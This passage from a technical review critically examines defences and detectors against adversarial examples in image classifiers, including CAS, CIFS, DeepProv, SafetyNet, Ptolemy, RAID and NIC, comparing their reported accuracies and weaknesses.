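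In the original tests, CAS raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 46.5% to 48.9% under 20-step PGD, and from 45.1% to 83.3% under NAttack, a black-box attack. The NAttack result should have raised suspicion, because PGD could still fool the defended network on about half of the images. The 83.3% accuracy mostly means that NAttack failed to find adversarial images that exist.

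Yan and colleagues objected that Bai and colleagues had never shown that CAS suppresses the channels it was meant to suppress. They also retested CAS, letting the attacker choose how much to target the network's final output versus the added classifiers. The next table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| What the attack targets | Accuracy with CAS |
|---|---|
| The final output only | 88.5% |
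| The final output and the added classifiers equally | 52.9% |
| All added classifiers | 47.1% |
| The first added classifier only | 45.3% |

The same network without CAS scored 46.6%, so CAS made it slightly worse. The 88.5% is higher than the CAS network's 86.7% on unaltered images, so this version of the attack was, if anything, helping the classifier. CAS also did slightly worse than no defence under a version of AutoAttack made up of APGD and Square (42.7% against 44.0%).

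Yan and colleagues proposed a replacement, Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS), which also starts from an early guess at the class. It calculates how much each channel contributes to the logits of the two most likely classes and scales the channels accordingly, so that those with negative contributions end up near zero. Against the strongest of the same adaptive attacks, CIFS raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 46.6% to 51.2%. In a separate comparison, accuracy on cats rose from 16.7% to 22.3%.

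But most of this gain came from avoiding overfitting late in training. The comparison above uses each network at the end of training, when the one without CIFS had already become less robust. With each network taken at its best point, accuracy under 100-step PGD is 49.5% without CIFS and 49.8% with it. On a larger network, it is 54.2% without CIFS and 52.0% with it. CIFS also lowered accuracy when Yan and colleagues combined it with TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training. Suppressing the channels that attacks over-activate therefore seems to add very little robustness beyond what good adversarial training already provides.

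*Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) raises a different objection to both defences. Attacks change only some of the positions in a channel's grid, so scaling the whole channel by one factor is too crude. The paper proposes scaling each position separately, which reaches 82.35% on CIFAR-10 under a CW attack with ResNet-18. That result is hard to trust because CAS also scored above 80% until the attacker targeted the right part of the network. The objection about positions is still fair, and it applies equally to any detector that uses channel averages.

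### DeepProv's two statistics per unit

DeepProv, the 2025 system from Ben Hmida and colleagues, uses activation frequency and average activation to diagnose attacks. For each image, it builds an inference provenance graph, which records the active units, their activations and the weights that connect them. It then computes both measures for each unit, once over the benign graphs and once over the adversarial ones.

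They studied three image classifiers and two malware classifiers. The image classifiers were a small MNIST network with hidden layers of 350 and 50 neurons and two CIFAR-10 networks, a plain convolutional one and a ResNet-18. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, APGD-DLR, SPSA, Square and SIT, with a budget of up to 0.3, which is very large for CIFAR-10.

The box plots for each layer show both statistics, with one box for benign images and one for each attack. Ben Hmida and colleagues report that the ranges clearly differ between benign and attacked images, and sometimes between attacks. In layer 3 of the MNIST network, for instance, FGSM and APGD-DLR produce different ranges of activation.

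Such plots average away the variation between images and mix the predicted classes, and they can also hide a difference completely. Suppose a layer has ten units, of which five fire on 90% of benign images and five on 10%. If an attack swapped the two groups' frequencies, every unit's frequency would change by 80 percentage points, but the box plot would look the same because it doesn't show which unit is which. The plots also have no control for harmless alterations. Random noise of the same size would shift some of the boxes too, so it's unclear how much of the shift is specific to attacks.

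### Silencing and resetting units

The repair tries to undo an attack by editing activations while the network runs, without changing its weights. It sorts units into groups.

- Units that fire on some adversarial images but never on benign ones. The repair sets these to zero.
- Units whose average activation differs between benign and adversarial images and that also matter to a second model. This model is a graph neural network, which reads the provenance graphs and tells benign from adversarial ones with 99% accuracy. An attribution method then scores how much each unit contributed to its verdict. Units that matter only for the adversarial verdict get priority over units that matter for both.

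For the second group, the repair moves each unit's activation towards a reference value by a fraction $\alpha$. The reference is usually the unit's mean activation on benign images, but if those activations are spread out, it is a value from one of their dense clusters. The best setting in the authors' tests was $\alpha = 1$, which replaces the activation with the reference.

The repair skips a unit if its activation exceeds the reference by more than $\beta$, the average absolute difference between the unit's activations on benign and adversarial images. With a reference of 1.0 and a $\beta$ of 0.6, an activation of 1.5 becomes 1.0 but an activation of 2.0 stays at 2.0. The repair leaves the most extreme values alone because some units have several normal levels of activation, and a value far from the reference may belong to another of these levels.

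(As printed, the update formula subtracts $\alpha\,\delta\,\text{sign}(\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the activation minus the reference. This would push an activation that is already too low even lower. The authors describe the update as a move towards the reference, so the formula is probably a slip.)

Finally, the repair scores each edit by adding the change in accuracy on benign images to the average change on attacked ones. An edit that loses 3 points on benign images and gains 20 on attacked images scores 17. The repair discards edits that score zero or less and applies the rest cumulatively, dropping any that lower the running total. Then it tries different orders for the layers. Because this search selects whatever raises accuracy, and the authors mention no separate set of images for it, the reported gains may be somewhat optimistic.

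### Accuracy before and after the repair

The table gives accuracy before and after the repair, when the authors built the repair from the same attack that they tested it on.

| Attack | MNIST network | CIFAR-10, plain network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.89% → 73.10% | 11.84% → 40.25% | 11.08% → 64.72% |
| PGD | 3.50% → 74.56% | 3.30% → 36.33% | 3.14% → 63.29% |
| APGD-DLR | 40.56% → 62.84% | 2.63% → 20.45% | 4.14% → 26.29% |
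| SPSA | 4.14% → 87.54% | 13.50% → 27.18% | 24.05% → 44.18% |
| Square | 38.43% → 58.30% | 3.45% → 26.22% | 4.14% → 37.57% |
| SIT | 53.33% → 78.68% | 0.00% → 17.04% | 0.78% → 17.65% |

These gains are large, and accuracy on benign images falls by at most 3.5 points. On the three image classifiers, repairing all the layers gains 48, 22 and 34 percentage points on average, less than the headline average of about 55% that Ben Hmida and colleagues report for repairing a single layer across all their models. The starting figures also vary between tables, with ResNet-18 under PGD at 3.14% in one and 7.15% in another, but this difference is small compared with the gains.

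On ResNet-18, the repair didn't work well on its own. The authors attribute this to the network's many parameters and varied activations, which make it hard to choose a good reference value. They therefore added a separate detector and repaired only the inputs it flagged as adversarial. They don't describe this detector or give its error rates. The ResNet-18 results depend on a detector that already works, so they aren't evidence that unit statistics make detection possible.

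On MNIST, repairing layer 0 alone raises accuracy under FGSM to 63.7%, while repairing only the first hidden layer raises it to 10.8% and repairing only the second raises it to 9.0%. But layer 0 is the flattened input, so its 784 "units" are the pixels. MNIST digits sit on a black background, and many pixels near the edge are black in almost every image. An attack with a large budget makes them grey, and a rule that silences units which fire only under attack would turn them black again. Most of the rise from 5.89% to 73.10% is therefore probably due to cleaning up the image, and is only weak evidence about hidden units.

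ResNet-18 is more informative, because all the repaired layers are inside the network.

| Layer repaired | FGSM | PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| First convolution, 64 channels | 14.3% | 11.1% | 21.5% |
| Normalisation and ReLU, 64 channels | 21.0% | 21.0% | 26.3% |
| Block with 64 channels | 35.2% | 13.0% | 25.9% |
| Block with 128 channels | 45.3% | 60.7% | 36.1% |
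| Block with 256 channels | 58.2% | 46.2% | 20.9% |
| Block with 512 channels | 11.7% | 7.6% | 28.1% |
| Final averages, 512 channels | 11.6% | 7.5% | 8.7% |

The paper's conclusion is that early layers matter most, but the middle layers do best here. Resetting the final averages does almost nothing against FGSM and PGD, even though Bai and colleagues and Yan and colleagues saw clear effects of attacks in the same kind of numbers. This is probably because the reference value comes from benign images of all classes together. The reset gives a channel the same value on every image, so it removes information that helps tell a frog from a truck along with the attack's influence.

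One result for the plain CIFAR-10 network suggests that the search adds a lot of noise. Layer 5 is a dropout layer, which normally does nothing outside training, so it should have the same activations as layer 4. Yet repairing layer 4 gives 16.9% under FGSM, while repairing layer 5 gives 30.1%. If identical activations can lead to such different results, small differences between layers aren't worth interpreting.

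How well a repair carries over to other attacks is a further clue, since it indicates whether different attacks disturb the same units. Here are the MNIST results, with one row per repair and one column per attack:

| Repair built from | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | APGD-DLR | Square | SIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 5.9% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 40.6% | 38.4% | 53.3% |
| FGSM | 73.1% | 73.8% | 80.2% | 50.3% | 40.5% | 73.1% |
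| PGD | 73.8% | 74.6% | 79.7% | 49.6% | 39.3% | 70.0% |
| SPSA | 71.2% | 72.5% | 87.5% | 25.2% | 27.6% | 65.1% |
| APGD-DLR | 9.2% | 6.2% | 9.7% | 62.8% | 56.7% | 68.6% |
| Square | 9.0% | 5.9% | 10.5% | 61.7% | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| SIT | 73.2% | 56.8% | 12.2% | 53.0% | 48.2% | 78.7% |

A repair for FGSM, PGD or SPSA also works well against the other two attacks, and the same is true of APGD-DLR and Square. Repairs from one group help little against attacks in the other, and the SPSA repair even lowers accuracy under APGD-DLR from 40.6% to 25.2%. The two groups may disturb different units, or the cause may be attack strength, since the first group leaves the unrepaired network with under 6% accuracy and the second with about 40%. APGD-DLR is strangely much weaker than plain PGD here, although Croce and Hein designed APGD as an improvement on PGD. The paper gives only an upper limit for the budget,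 so the attacks may not all have used the same one.

Repairs transfer just as unevenly between attacks on ResNet-18. The FGSM repair gives 65.9% accuracy under PGD, slightly more than the PGD repair does, but only 12.0% under SIT. The Square repair leaves accuracy under FGSM almost unchanged at 11.3%. A detector that looks for the units disturbed by one attack may therefore miss another.

### What the repair shows about cause

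The repair changes chosen activations without changing the image or the weights, and many labels become correct again. Because it is an intervention, it is better evidence than a box plot, which shows only that activations and attacks are correlated. Ben Hmida and colleagues report that switching off a single unit sometimes improves robustness by 20%. At least some of the attack's effect must therefore pass through the edited units.

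It's less clear that these units are special. The attacked images in these tests were made to fool the unrepaired network, and an image that is only just misclassified might be classified correctly again after almost any change to the network. DeepProv's tests don't include the obvious control, which is to edit the same number of randomly chosen units.

Two of the other studies did run this control. Xu and colleagues switched off the ten most sensitive of 2,048 channels in the last block of ResNet-152. Accuracy under 100-step PGD rose from 15.7% to 33.6%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 78.2% to 75.9%. When they switched off ten random channels instead, accuracy under attack was 14.3%. So the choice of channels mattered, but accuracy with the sensitive channels off still fell as the attack got longer, from 60.1% after 10 steps to 33.6% after 100.

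Kulkarni and Weng kept only the 50 most important units for the class that the network first predicts. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.2% to 59.6%, while keeping 50 random units per class made no difference. The gain shrank to 1.8 points when they counted the classifier as fooled on an image if any of nine attacks succeeded, including some that targeted the defence's reliance on its first prediction. The gain vanished without the random noise that they add to the image before the first prediction.

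Ben Hmida and colleagues did not test the repair against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could include the repaired activations in the gradient calculation and look for a perturbation that works through the units the repair doesn't change. Given what happened to CAS, the accuracies after repair should count only as results against fixed attacks.

Showing that a unit helped cause the wrong label doesn't make it useful to a detector. In version B of the frog example, channel 1 falls from 1.0 to 0.1. Restoring it to 1.0 makes the truck logit 0.3 lower than the frog logit, so the label returns to "frog", which shows that the channel's fall was part of the cause. But 0.1 is an ordinary value for a truck, so it wouldn't help a detector identify the attack. Conversely, a channel with equal weights to both classes could rise to ten times its normal level as a side effect of the attack.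 Resetting it wouldn't change which of the two classes wins, but the rise would be easy to detect.

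## Detectors that read which units fire

A detector can record only whether each unit fires, or at most a coarse level of how strongly. Researchers hope that such a simple record will keep the detector from overfitting to one attack and will be hard for an attacker to imitate.

### SafetyNet

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, start from the hypothesis that attacks produce patterns in a classifier's late ReLU layers that natural images don't. Their detector works as follows:

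1. The classifier processes the image as usual, and the detector reads the outputs of a late layer. For ImageNet, this is the last hidden layer of VGG19, which has 4,096 neurons.
2. The detector cuts each output into levels. One threshold gives a binary code, and three thresholds give a code with four levels. Lu and colleagues don't say which thresholds they used.
3. A support vector machine, a standard two-class classifier, compares the code with stored codes from natural and adversarial training images.
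4. If the result is "adversarial", the system rejects the image. Otherwise it outputs the predicted class.

The comparison uses the formula

$$f(\mathbf{c}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i y_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{c} - \mathbf{c}_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + b,$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ is the new code and $\mathbf{c}_i$ a stored one. The label $y_i$ is +1 for one kind of image and −1 for the other, and the sign of $f$ decides the verdict. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $b$, while $\sigma$ controls how quickly a stored code loses influence with distance.

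For binary codes, the squared distance is the number of units on which two codes disagree. With $\sigma^2 = 2$, a stored code that differs on 4 units has its weight multiplied by $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, and one that differs on 40 units by $e^{-10} \approx 0.00005$, so only close matches have much effect. If the four-level codes use the numbers 0 to 3, a one-level change adds 1 to the squared distance and a change from 0 to 3 adds 9.

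SafetyNet can also reject images that the classifier labels with low confidence. On CIFAR-10, it rejects an image if the runner-up class has more than a quarter of the top class's probability, a rule that rejects 7.2% of benign images. This helps with attacks like DeepFool, which changes an image just enough to flip its label. Lu and colleagues found that such images sometimes have fairly ordinary codes, but that the classifier labels them with low confidence.

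### How well SafetyNet detects fixed attacks

The paper presents detection under fixed attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as curves rather than tables. SafetyNet did about as well as an earlier detector by Metzen and colleagues when the training and test attacks were the same, and better when they differed. The earlier detector is a small neural network that reads the original, continuous activations. Lu and colleagues think SafetyNet did better when the attacks differed because its coarse codes hide irrelevant detail.

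The figures come from SceneProof, a collection of photographs paired with depth maps. A VGG19 classifier decides whether each pair shows a real scene, and the attacker may change only the depth map. Except in the last row, the table gives the share of pairs that the classifier mislabels and the detector misses.

| | No detector | Metzen's detector | SafetyNet, one layer | SafetyNet, three layers |
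|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted as real, no attack | 16.3% | 8.4% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| Fakes accepted as real, gradient attack | 32.8% | 13.4% | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Real pairs labelled fake, gradient attack | 55.3% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Fakes accepted as real, average of four attacks | 28.6% | 12.8% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Real pairs labelled fake, average of four attacks | 30.9% | 12.3% | 8.3% | 6.4% |
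| Correctly labelled real pairs rejected, no attack | – | 10.2% | 9.4% | 9.9% |

When the detector uses three layers, the gradient attack gets no more fakes accepted than the classifier already accepts without an attack. But the detector also rejects about one in ten real pairs that the classifier classifies correctly. On the full test set, the one-layer version flags 81.0% of attacked real pairs and 88.6% of attacked fakes, along with 11.6% of unaltered real pairs and 17.1% of unaltered fakes. Those false-positive rates are well above the usual 1% or 5%.

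The codes also react to things other than attacks. A version that combines two layers flags 82.2% of pairs with heavy JPEG compression, about the same share as for attacked pairs. Lu and colleagues count this as a success because SceneProof labels compressed pairs "fake", but in an ordinary image classifier these detections would be false alarms.

### Why discrete codes might be hard to attack

An attacker trying to evade the detector would normally follow the gradient of its score. Cutting outputs into levels removes most of this gradient. If the threshold is 0.5, raising an activation from 0.3 to 0.4 doesn't change the code, so the attacker can't tell that the change was in the right direction. A small $\sigma$ makes the gradient even less useful, since the score barely changes unless the code is already close to a stored one.

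Lu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that searching for an adversarial image with a prescribed code is intractable. They assume that a unit responds strongly only in a few small, separate regions of the space of possible images, so the images that give this unit a chosen bit form disconnected pieces.

The argument is weak because a problem can be non-convex in general and still be easy to solve in practice. Fooling an undefended classifier is also a non-convex problem, and PGD routinely solves it. Flat gradients don't guarantee that an attack will fail either, as the gradient-free attack on PixelDefend showed. An attacker can also replace each step function with a smooth curve, which Lu and colleagues tried with limited success.

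### Neuron coverage and Dense-Layer Analysis

Programmers often measure how much of a program their tests actually run. Neuron coverage, which DeepXplore introduced in 2017, applies the same idea to neural networks. As *Fuzzing the brain* (2025) defines it, a test image activates a neuron if the neuron's output is at least $t$. For a set of test images $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, coverage is therefore

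$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : a_n(x) \geq t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

If one image activates three of ten neurons and another activates four, with one in common, the two images together cover 60% of the neurons. Testers measure coverage to find images that exercise parts of the network that earlier tests missed. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists many later variants. One from 2018 splits each neuron's usual range into equal bins, much like SafetyNet's four-level codes, and counts the bins that the tests reach.

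For a single image, coverage is the share of neurons that fire. This makes it a poor detection score, because two images can both have 30% coverage without sharing any active neurons. Coverage also depends on the class. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, ran 1,000 MNIST images through three networks and found that images of the same digit activate similar neurons, while images of different digits activate clearly different ones.

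In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) took from coverage testing the idea that adversarial images leave a recognisable pattern in a classifier's fully connected ("dense") layers. Their detector joins the raw activation values of all the dense layers into one list and passes it to a second neural network, the alarm model. They call these values "dense layer neuron coverage", but they don't apply a firing threshold. Sperl (2023), in *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis*, also describes the signal as activation values. Dense-Layer Analysis is therefore evidence about how strongly units respond, and provides little evidence about how well a detector would work from firing alone.

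The alarm model has six dense layers and learns from benign images and images made with one attack. Sperl and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the true-positive rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Against the attack used in training, F1 was 0.975 to 0.993 on MNIST and 0.727 to 0.855 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 scores are less impressive than they look, because a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 when half the images are adversarial, as they were here. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged an average of 22% of benign images and missed 16% of adversarial ones. CW was the hardest attack to catch, with an average F1 of 0.50 across alarm models trained on various attacks.

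Two further tests suggest that the pattern is related to attacks in particular. When Sperl and colleagues added noise to benign images, matching the size of the adversarial changes, F1 against FGSM on a CIFAR-10 ResNet fell only from 0.815 to 0.791. They also trained an alarm model to spot the classifier's ordinary mistakes, and it failed.

When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, 84.1% of attacks on a CIFAR-10 network still succeeded. The average L2 change to an image rose from 0.14 to 5.06, which is very large for CIFAR-10. But Sperl and colleagues used the same attack settings with and without the detector, so a better-tuned attack might have needed a smaller change.

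Pu and colleagues' own detector is also named after neuron coverage but doesn't use firing bits. It adds random noise to the image and measures how much each unit's output changes, on the theory that adversarial images lie close to a boundary between classes. On one CIFAR-10 network, a version trained on FGSM had an AUC of at least 99% against FGSM, PGD, CW and DeepFool, and 89% against JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a lot. The paper has no test against an attacker who knows about the detector.

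### Ptolemy

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) records whether each activation contributed much to the predicted class, rather than whether the unit fired. It builds on the "effective path" from *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019).

Suppose the predicted class has a logit of 2.0, the sum of contributions 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. Each contribution is an activation multiplied by its weight. Ptolemy picks the fewest activations that together supply at least a share $\theta$ of the total. With $\theta = 0.5$, they must supply at least 1.0, so it picks the first two. It then applies the same rule to each of these, working backwards to the first layer. The result is the image's path, a string of bits with a 1 for every important activation. In a convolutional layer, each position in a channel's grid has its own bit,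 so the path contains spatial detail that channel averages lose.

For each class, Ptolemy also builds a class path. An activation belongs to it if it was important on at least one correctly classified training image of that class. The similarity between an image's path $P(x)$ and the path $P_c$ of its predicted class is

$$S = \frac{|P(x) \cap P_c|}{|P(x)|}.$$

If an image has 200 important activations and 180 of them are in the class path, the similarity $S$ is 0.9. A random forest of 100 small decision trees then uses $S$ to classify the image as benign or adversarial. On a small MNIST network, Qiu and colleagues found that $S$ was almost exactly 1 for nearly all benign test images and below 1 for most adversarial ones.

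The class path doesn't record how often an activation is important. Suppose an activation is important on only one of 5,000 benign frog images, but on 40% of attacked images that the classifier labels as frogs. If it is important on a new image, that is strong evidence of an attack, yet Ptolemy treats it as normal. This may be why a higher $\theta$ isn't always better. On AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, the AUC averaged over five fixed attacks was 86% with $\theta = 0.1$, 94% with 0.5 and 91% with 0.9. Gan and colleagues attribute the drop at 0.9 to growing overlap between class paths.

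In other tests, Ptolemy's AUC against CW was 95% on ImageNet and 96% on CIFAR-10. On ResNet-50, a deeper ImageNet network, its AUC was 90.0%, compared with 89.8% for the effective-path method. Gan and colleagues report that Ptolemy detected every attack on a DenseNet classifier with no false positives. They give only AUCs for the other tests.

The main advance over effective paths is speed. The most accurate version takes about 12 times as long as ordinary classification on AlexNet and 195 times as long on ResNet-18, even with purpose-built hardware. A faster version selects activations by their size as soon as each layer finishes, without tracing contributions backwards. This is close to a plain firing test, and it adds 2% to the running time on AlexNet. Its AUC there is 3 points below that of effective paths, so most of the signal doesn't seem to depend on working out which activations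 supported the prediction.

### What a firing code leaves out

The table shows the outputs of four made-up units on three images. The binary code uses a threshold of 0, and the four-level code uses thresholds of 0, 1 and 3.

| Image | Outputs | Binary code | Four-level code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.8, 0, 1.1, 0.5 | 1011 | 1021 |
| Attacked, five times as strong | 4.0, 0, 5.5, 2.5 | 1011 | 3032 |
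| Attacked, stronger still | 40, 0, 55, 2.5 | 1011 | 3032 |

A detector that reads the binary code can't distinguish any of these images. A four-level code separates the benign image from the other two, but not those two from each other. If the next layer is linear and has no biases, multiplying every output by five also multiplies every logit by five, so the first two images have the same predicted class, and comparing their codes with typical codes for that class doesn't help either. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) discusses a similar complaint, that coverage measures should describe a neuron's continuous output instead of dividing it by thresholds.

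The best recent evidence on how much this matters comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*. They retested the effective-path method, which checks only whether connections belong to the class path. They also built a version that reads activation values from 21 sequences of units drawn at random from the same class path. Here are the true-positive rates on two CIFAR-10 networks at a 5% false-positive rate:

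| Attack | ResNet-44, path only | ResNet-44, values | VGG16, path only | VGG16, values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.3% | 99.9% | 44.8% | 59.0% |
| PGD | 29.1% | 93.3% | 71.2% | 46.0% |
| JSMA | 79.9% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 95.7% |
| CW | 38.6% | 33.2% | 77.7% | 88.1% |
| DeepFool | 40.6% | 33.1% | 72.6% | 82.8% |

The version with values caught more FGSM images than the version without them on all five networks in the study, and more PGD images on four. On four networks, though, it caught fewer CW and DeepFool images. A likely reason is that FGSM and PGD often overshoot the point where the label flips, while CW and DeepFool barely pass it. The version with values also uses a different classification method, so the differences may not come from the values alone.

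Zhao and colleagues point out that path similarity fails when the classifier is confident in a wrong answer. Their clearest example is "fooling images", meaningless patterns that a classifier labels with high confidence. On these, path similarity had AUCs of 48% and 42% for the two CIFAR-10 networks, while the values gave nearly 100%. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that SafetyNet caught confident adversarial images more easily. The results may differ because an effective path contains only what supports the predicted class, so an image with strong support for that class can look normal. SafetyNet's code covers every unit in the layer, including those with no bearing on the prediction.

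Recent detectors, including those of Zhao and colleagues and Pu and colleagues, mostly keep activation magnitudes. The closest recent work on firing alone is *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026), which studies a spiking network, where each unit either emits a pulse or stays silent at each time step. For each unit, it finds the units in the previous layer that tend to fire at the same moments, then tracks how the unit responds when many of them fire together. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, FGSM disrupted this relationship, mostly in early and middle layers, but random noise disrupted it too. According to the paper, work to measure how well the method detects anomalies is ongoing.

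## Detectors that read how strongly units respond

A detector that reads activations directly has to classify an image as benign or adversarial from hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its designers can train it on both kinds of image, or model the activations of benign images alone and flag any image whose activations fit that model poorly. Detectors also differ in how many units they read, with some using every unit in the network and others a few dozen.

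### RAID

Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020), in *RAID*, train an ordinary classifier to separate benign from adversarial activations. They build it in four steps:

1. Run benign images through the network and record the activation of every unit outside the input and output layers. Do the same for adversarial versions of these images.
2. For each unit, compute the absolute difference between its average activation on the benign images and on the adversarial ones.
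3. Discard the half of the units with the smallest differences.
4. Pick 64 of the remaining units at random and train a random forest of 32 decision trees on their activations.

A decision tree is a series of threshold tests, such as whether one unit's activation is above 0.8 and, if so, whether another's is below 0.1. The forest can therefore use both increases and decreases in activation, which would partly cancel in a plain sum. But it doesn't receive the predicted class, so it can compare an image with benign images of that class only if the 64 activations indicate the class.

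Eniser and colleagues tested RAID on an MNIST network with 320 units and a CIFAR-10 network with 2,208. They trained the forest on half of the test images and tested it on the other half. The attacks included BIM, which repeats small FGSM steps much as PGD does. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for a forest trained and tested on the same kind of attack.

| Attack | TPR | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
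| FGSM, PGD or BIM | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| JSMA | 93% | 13% | 96% |
| CW | 93% | 24% | 91% |
| DeepFool | 87% | 20% | 91% |
| All six together | 99% | 34% | 96% |

The perfect scores are for attacks with a budget of 0.3, which is very large for CIFAR-10. Against the subtler attacks, RAID raises far too many false alarms for most uses. The 34% false-alarm rate in the last row is probably so high because the forest trained on about seven adversarial images for every benign one, which biases it towards labelling images adversarial. Overall accuracy was still 95% because the test images had the same imbalance.

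RAID needs adversarial images for training, so its performance on attacks it hasn't seen is important. Eniser and colleagues grouped the attacks by the distance that each one limits. FGSM, PGD and BIM limit the L-infinity distance, and DeepFool and CW the L2 distance. JSMA limits the L0 distance, which is the number of changed pixel values. They then trained on one group and tested on another, with these AUCs on CIFAR-10:

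| Trained on | Tested on L-infinity attacks | Tested on L2 attacks | Tested on JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity attacks | – | 54% | 52% |
| L2 attacks | 95% | – | 91% |
| JSMA | 73% | 85% | – |

A forest trained on the L-infinity attacks is close to useless against the others. Eniser and colleagues conclude that training on stronger attacks helps against weaker ones, but not the other way round. A more specific explanation may be that the large budget, a change of 0.3 per pixel value, pushes activations far outside their normal range. The forest could then separate the training images with very loose thresholds, which a subtle attack never crosses. Even between the two L2 attacks, the AUC fell from 91% to 86% when the forest was trained on one and tested on the other.

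Discarding the units with the smallest differences matters more than picking those with the largest. With 64 units, random picks from the better half did about as well as the 64 units with the largest differences, and sometimes slightly better. Eniser and colleagues suggest that the top units may react to the same images and so add little to one another. Forests that used only the units with the smallest differences, however, had an AUC of 50% on CIFAR-10.

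Eniser and colleagues also compared RAID with two detectors that measure how surprising an activation pattern is. One estimates how probable the activations are. The other finds the most similar training image of the same class, then compares that image's distance from the new image with its distance from the nearest training image of another class. On CIFAR-10, the lowest AUC across all tests was 85% for RAID and 61% and 64% for the other two, even though Eniser and colleagues tried to pick the most effective layer for each of those two. One test included benign images with random noise added, so RAID isn't simply detecting noise.

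### A forerunner based on histograms

Pertigkiozoglou and Maragos (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used much simpler statistics. For each channel in the first convolutional layer of an MNIST network, they made a histogram of the absolute values of its outputs across all positions. They then trained a support vector machine on the concatenated histograms from 1,000 benign images and 1,000 BIM images.

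Unlike an average, a histogram distinguishes a strong response in one place from a weak response everywhere. But it discards the positions of the responses, so an attack could move a strong response to another part of the image without changing the histogram.

The detector caught 96.5% of BIM images, and 97.9% of its alarms were correct. With 2,000 test images of each kind, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 2%. It did equally well on DeepFool images, though it had not been trained on any. But when Pertigkiozoglou and Maragos added moderate random noise to the images, it caught only 75% of BIM images and its false-positive rate rose to about 19%.

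This sensitivity to noise suggests that much of the signal comes from MNIST's plain background. A first-layer filter that covers only black pixels always outputs its bias, so ordinary digits produce the same value at many positions. Almost any alteration, adversarial or not, would spread these values out.

A "reinforcement step" is meant to make the detector more robust. It changes the received image slightly to make the classifier more confident in its current prediction, and the detector then reads histograms from both versions. With noise, this step raised the detection rate on BIM from 75% to 87% and lowered the false-positive rate to about 15%, but without noise it made detection a little worse.

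### Modelling benign activations layer by layer

In *NIC* (2019), Ma, Liu and colleagues trained a detector only on benign images, so it can't overfit to a particular attack. They built it from "invariants", their term for models of how a network normally behaves. A value invariant models one layer's activations using a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the benign examples and scores a new image by how well it fits inside. Its similarity formula has the same bell shape as SafetyNet's, but uses activation values instead of discrete codes.

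NIC also checks how the evidence for each class changes from layer to layer. For every hidden layer, Ma and colleagues train a small extra classifier that predicts the image's class from that layer alone. They then train a second set of one-class models to recognise which pairs of predictions are normal for neighbouring layers. For example, a change from bat to bird may be normal, while a change from dog to bird is suspicious. They call these normal patterns provenance invariants. A final one-class model combines all the scores.

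The most useful test measures each part separately. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. It shows a range where Ma and colleagues tried two rules for choosing the target class.

| | Activation values only | Layer-to-layer predictions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign images flagged | 1.2% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| FGSM | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| BIM | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| CW, L-infinity version | 100% | 63–68% | 100% |
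| DeepFool | 78% | 69% | 91% |
| CW, L2 version | 82–88% | 89% | 96–100% |
| CW, L0 version | 63–68% | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| JSMA | 58–62% | 94–100% | 94–100% |

Activation values are excellent evidence of L-infinity attacks but much weaker evidence of attacks that change a few pixels a lot. Ma and colleagues attribute this to how many units each attack affects. An L-infinity attack slightly shifts many activations in the first few layers, and the small shifts add up. For example, if 2,000 units each change by 0.1, the total squared distance is 20, but if five units each change by 1, it is only 5.

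The contrast is even sharper on ImageNet. At a false-positive rate of 1.4%, the value models caught 99–100% of images from the L-infinity attacks, 53% from DeepFool and only 12–29% from the L0 version of CW. The full detector caught at least 89% of the images from every attack, but it also flagged 7.2–14.6% of benign images, depending on the network.

Each detection rate comes from only 100 adversarial images, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The combined false-positive rate in the table equals the sum of the other two, as it would if NIC flagged every image that either part flags and the two parts never raised a false alarm on the same benign image. Some of the gain from combining the two parts therefore comes from accepting more false alarms.

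The shape of the boundary also affects detection. On an MNIST network, the bell-shaped formula caught every gradient-based attack, a polynomial boundary caught 79–89%, and a flat one caught 8–24%. Ma and colleagues don't give false-positive rates for the alternatives, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that benign activations can occupy a region too irregular to describe with a simple limit on each unit.

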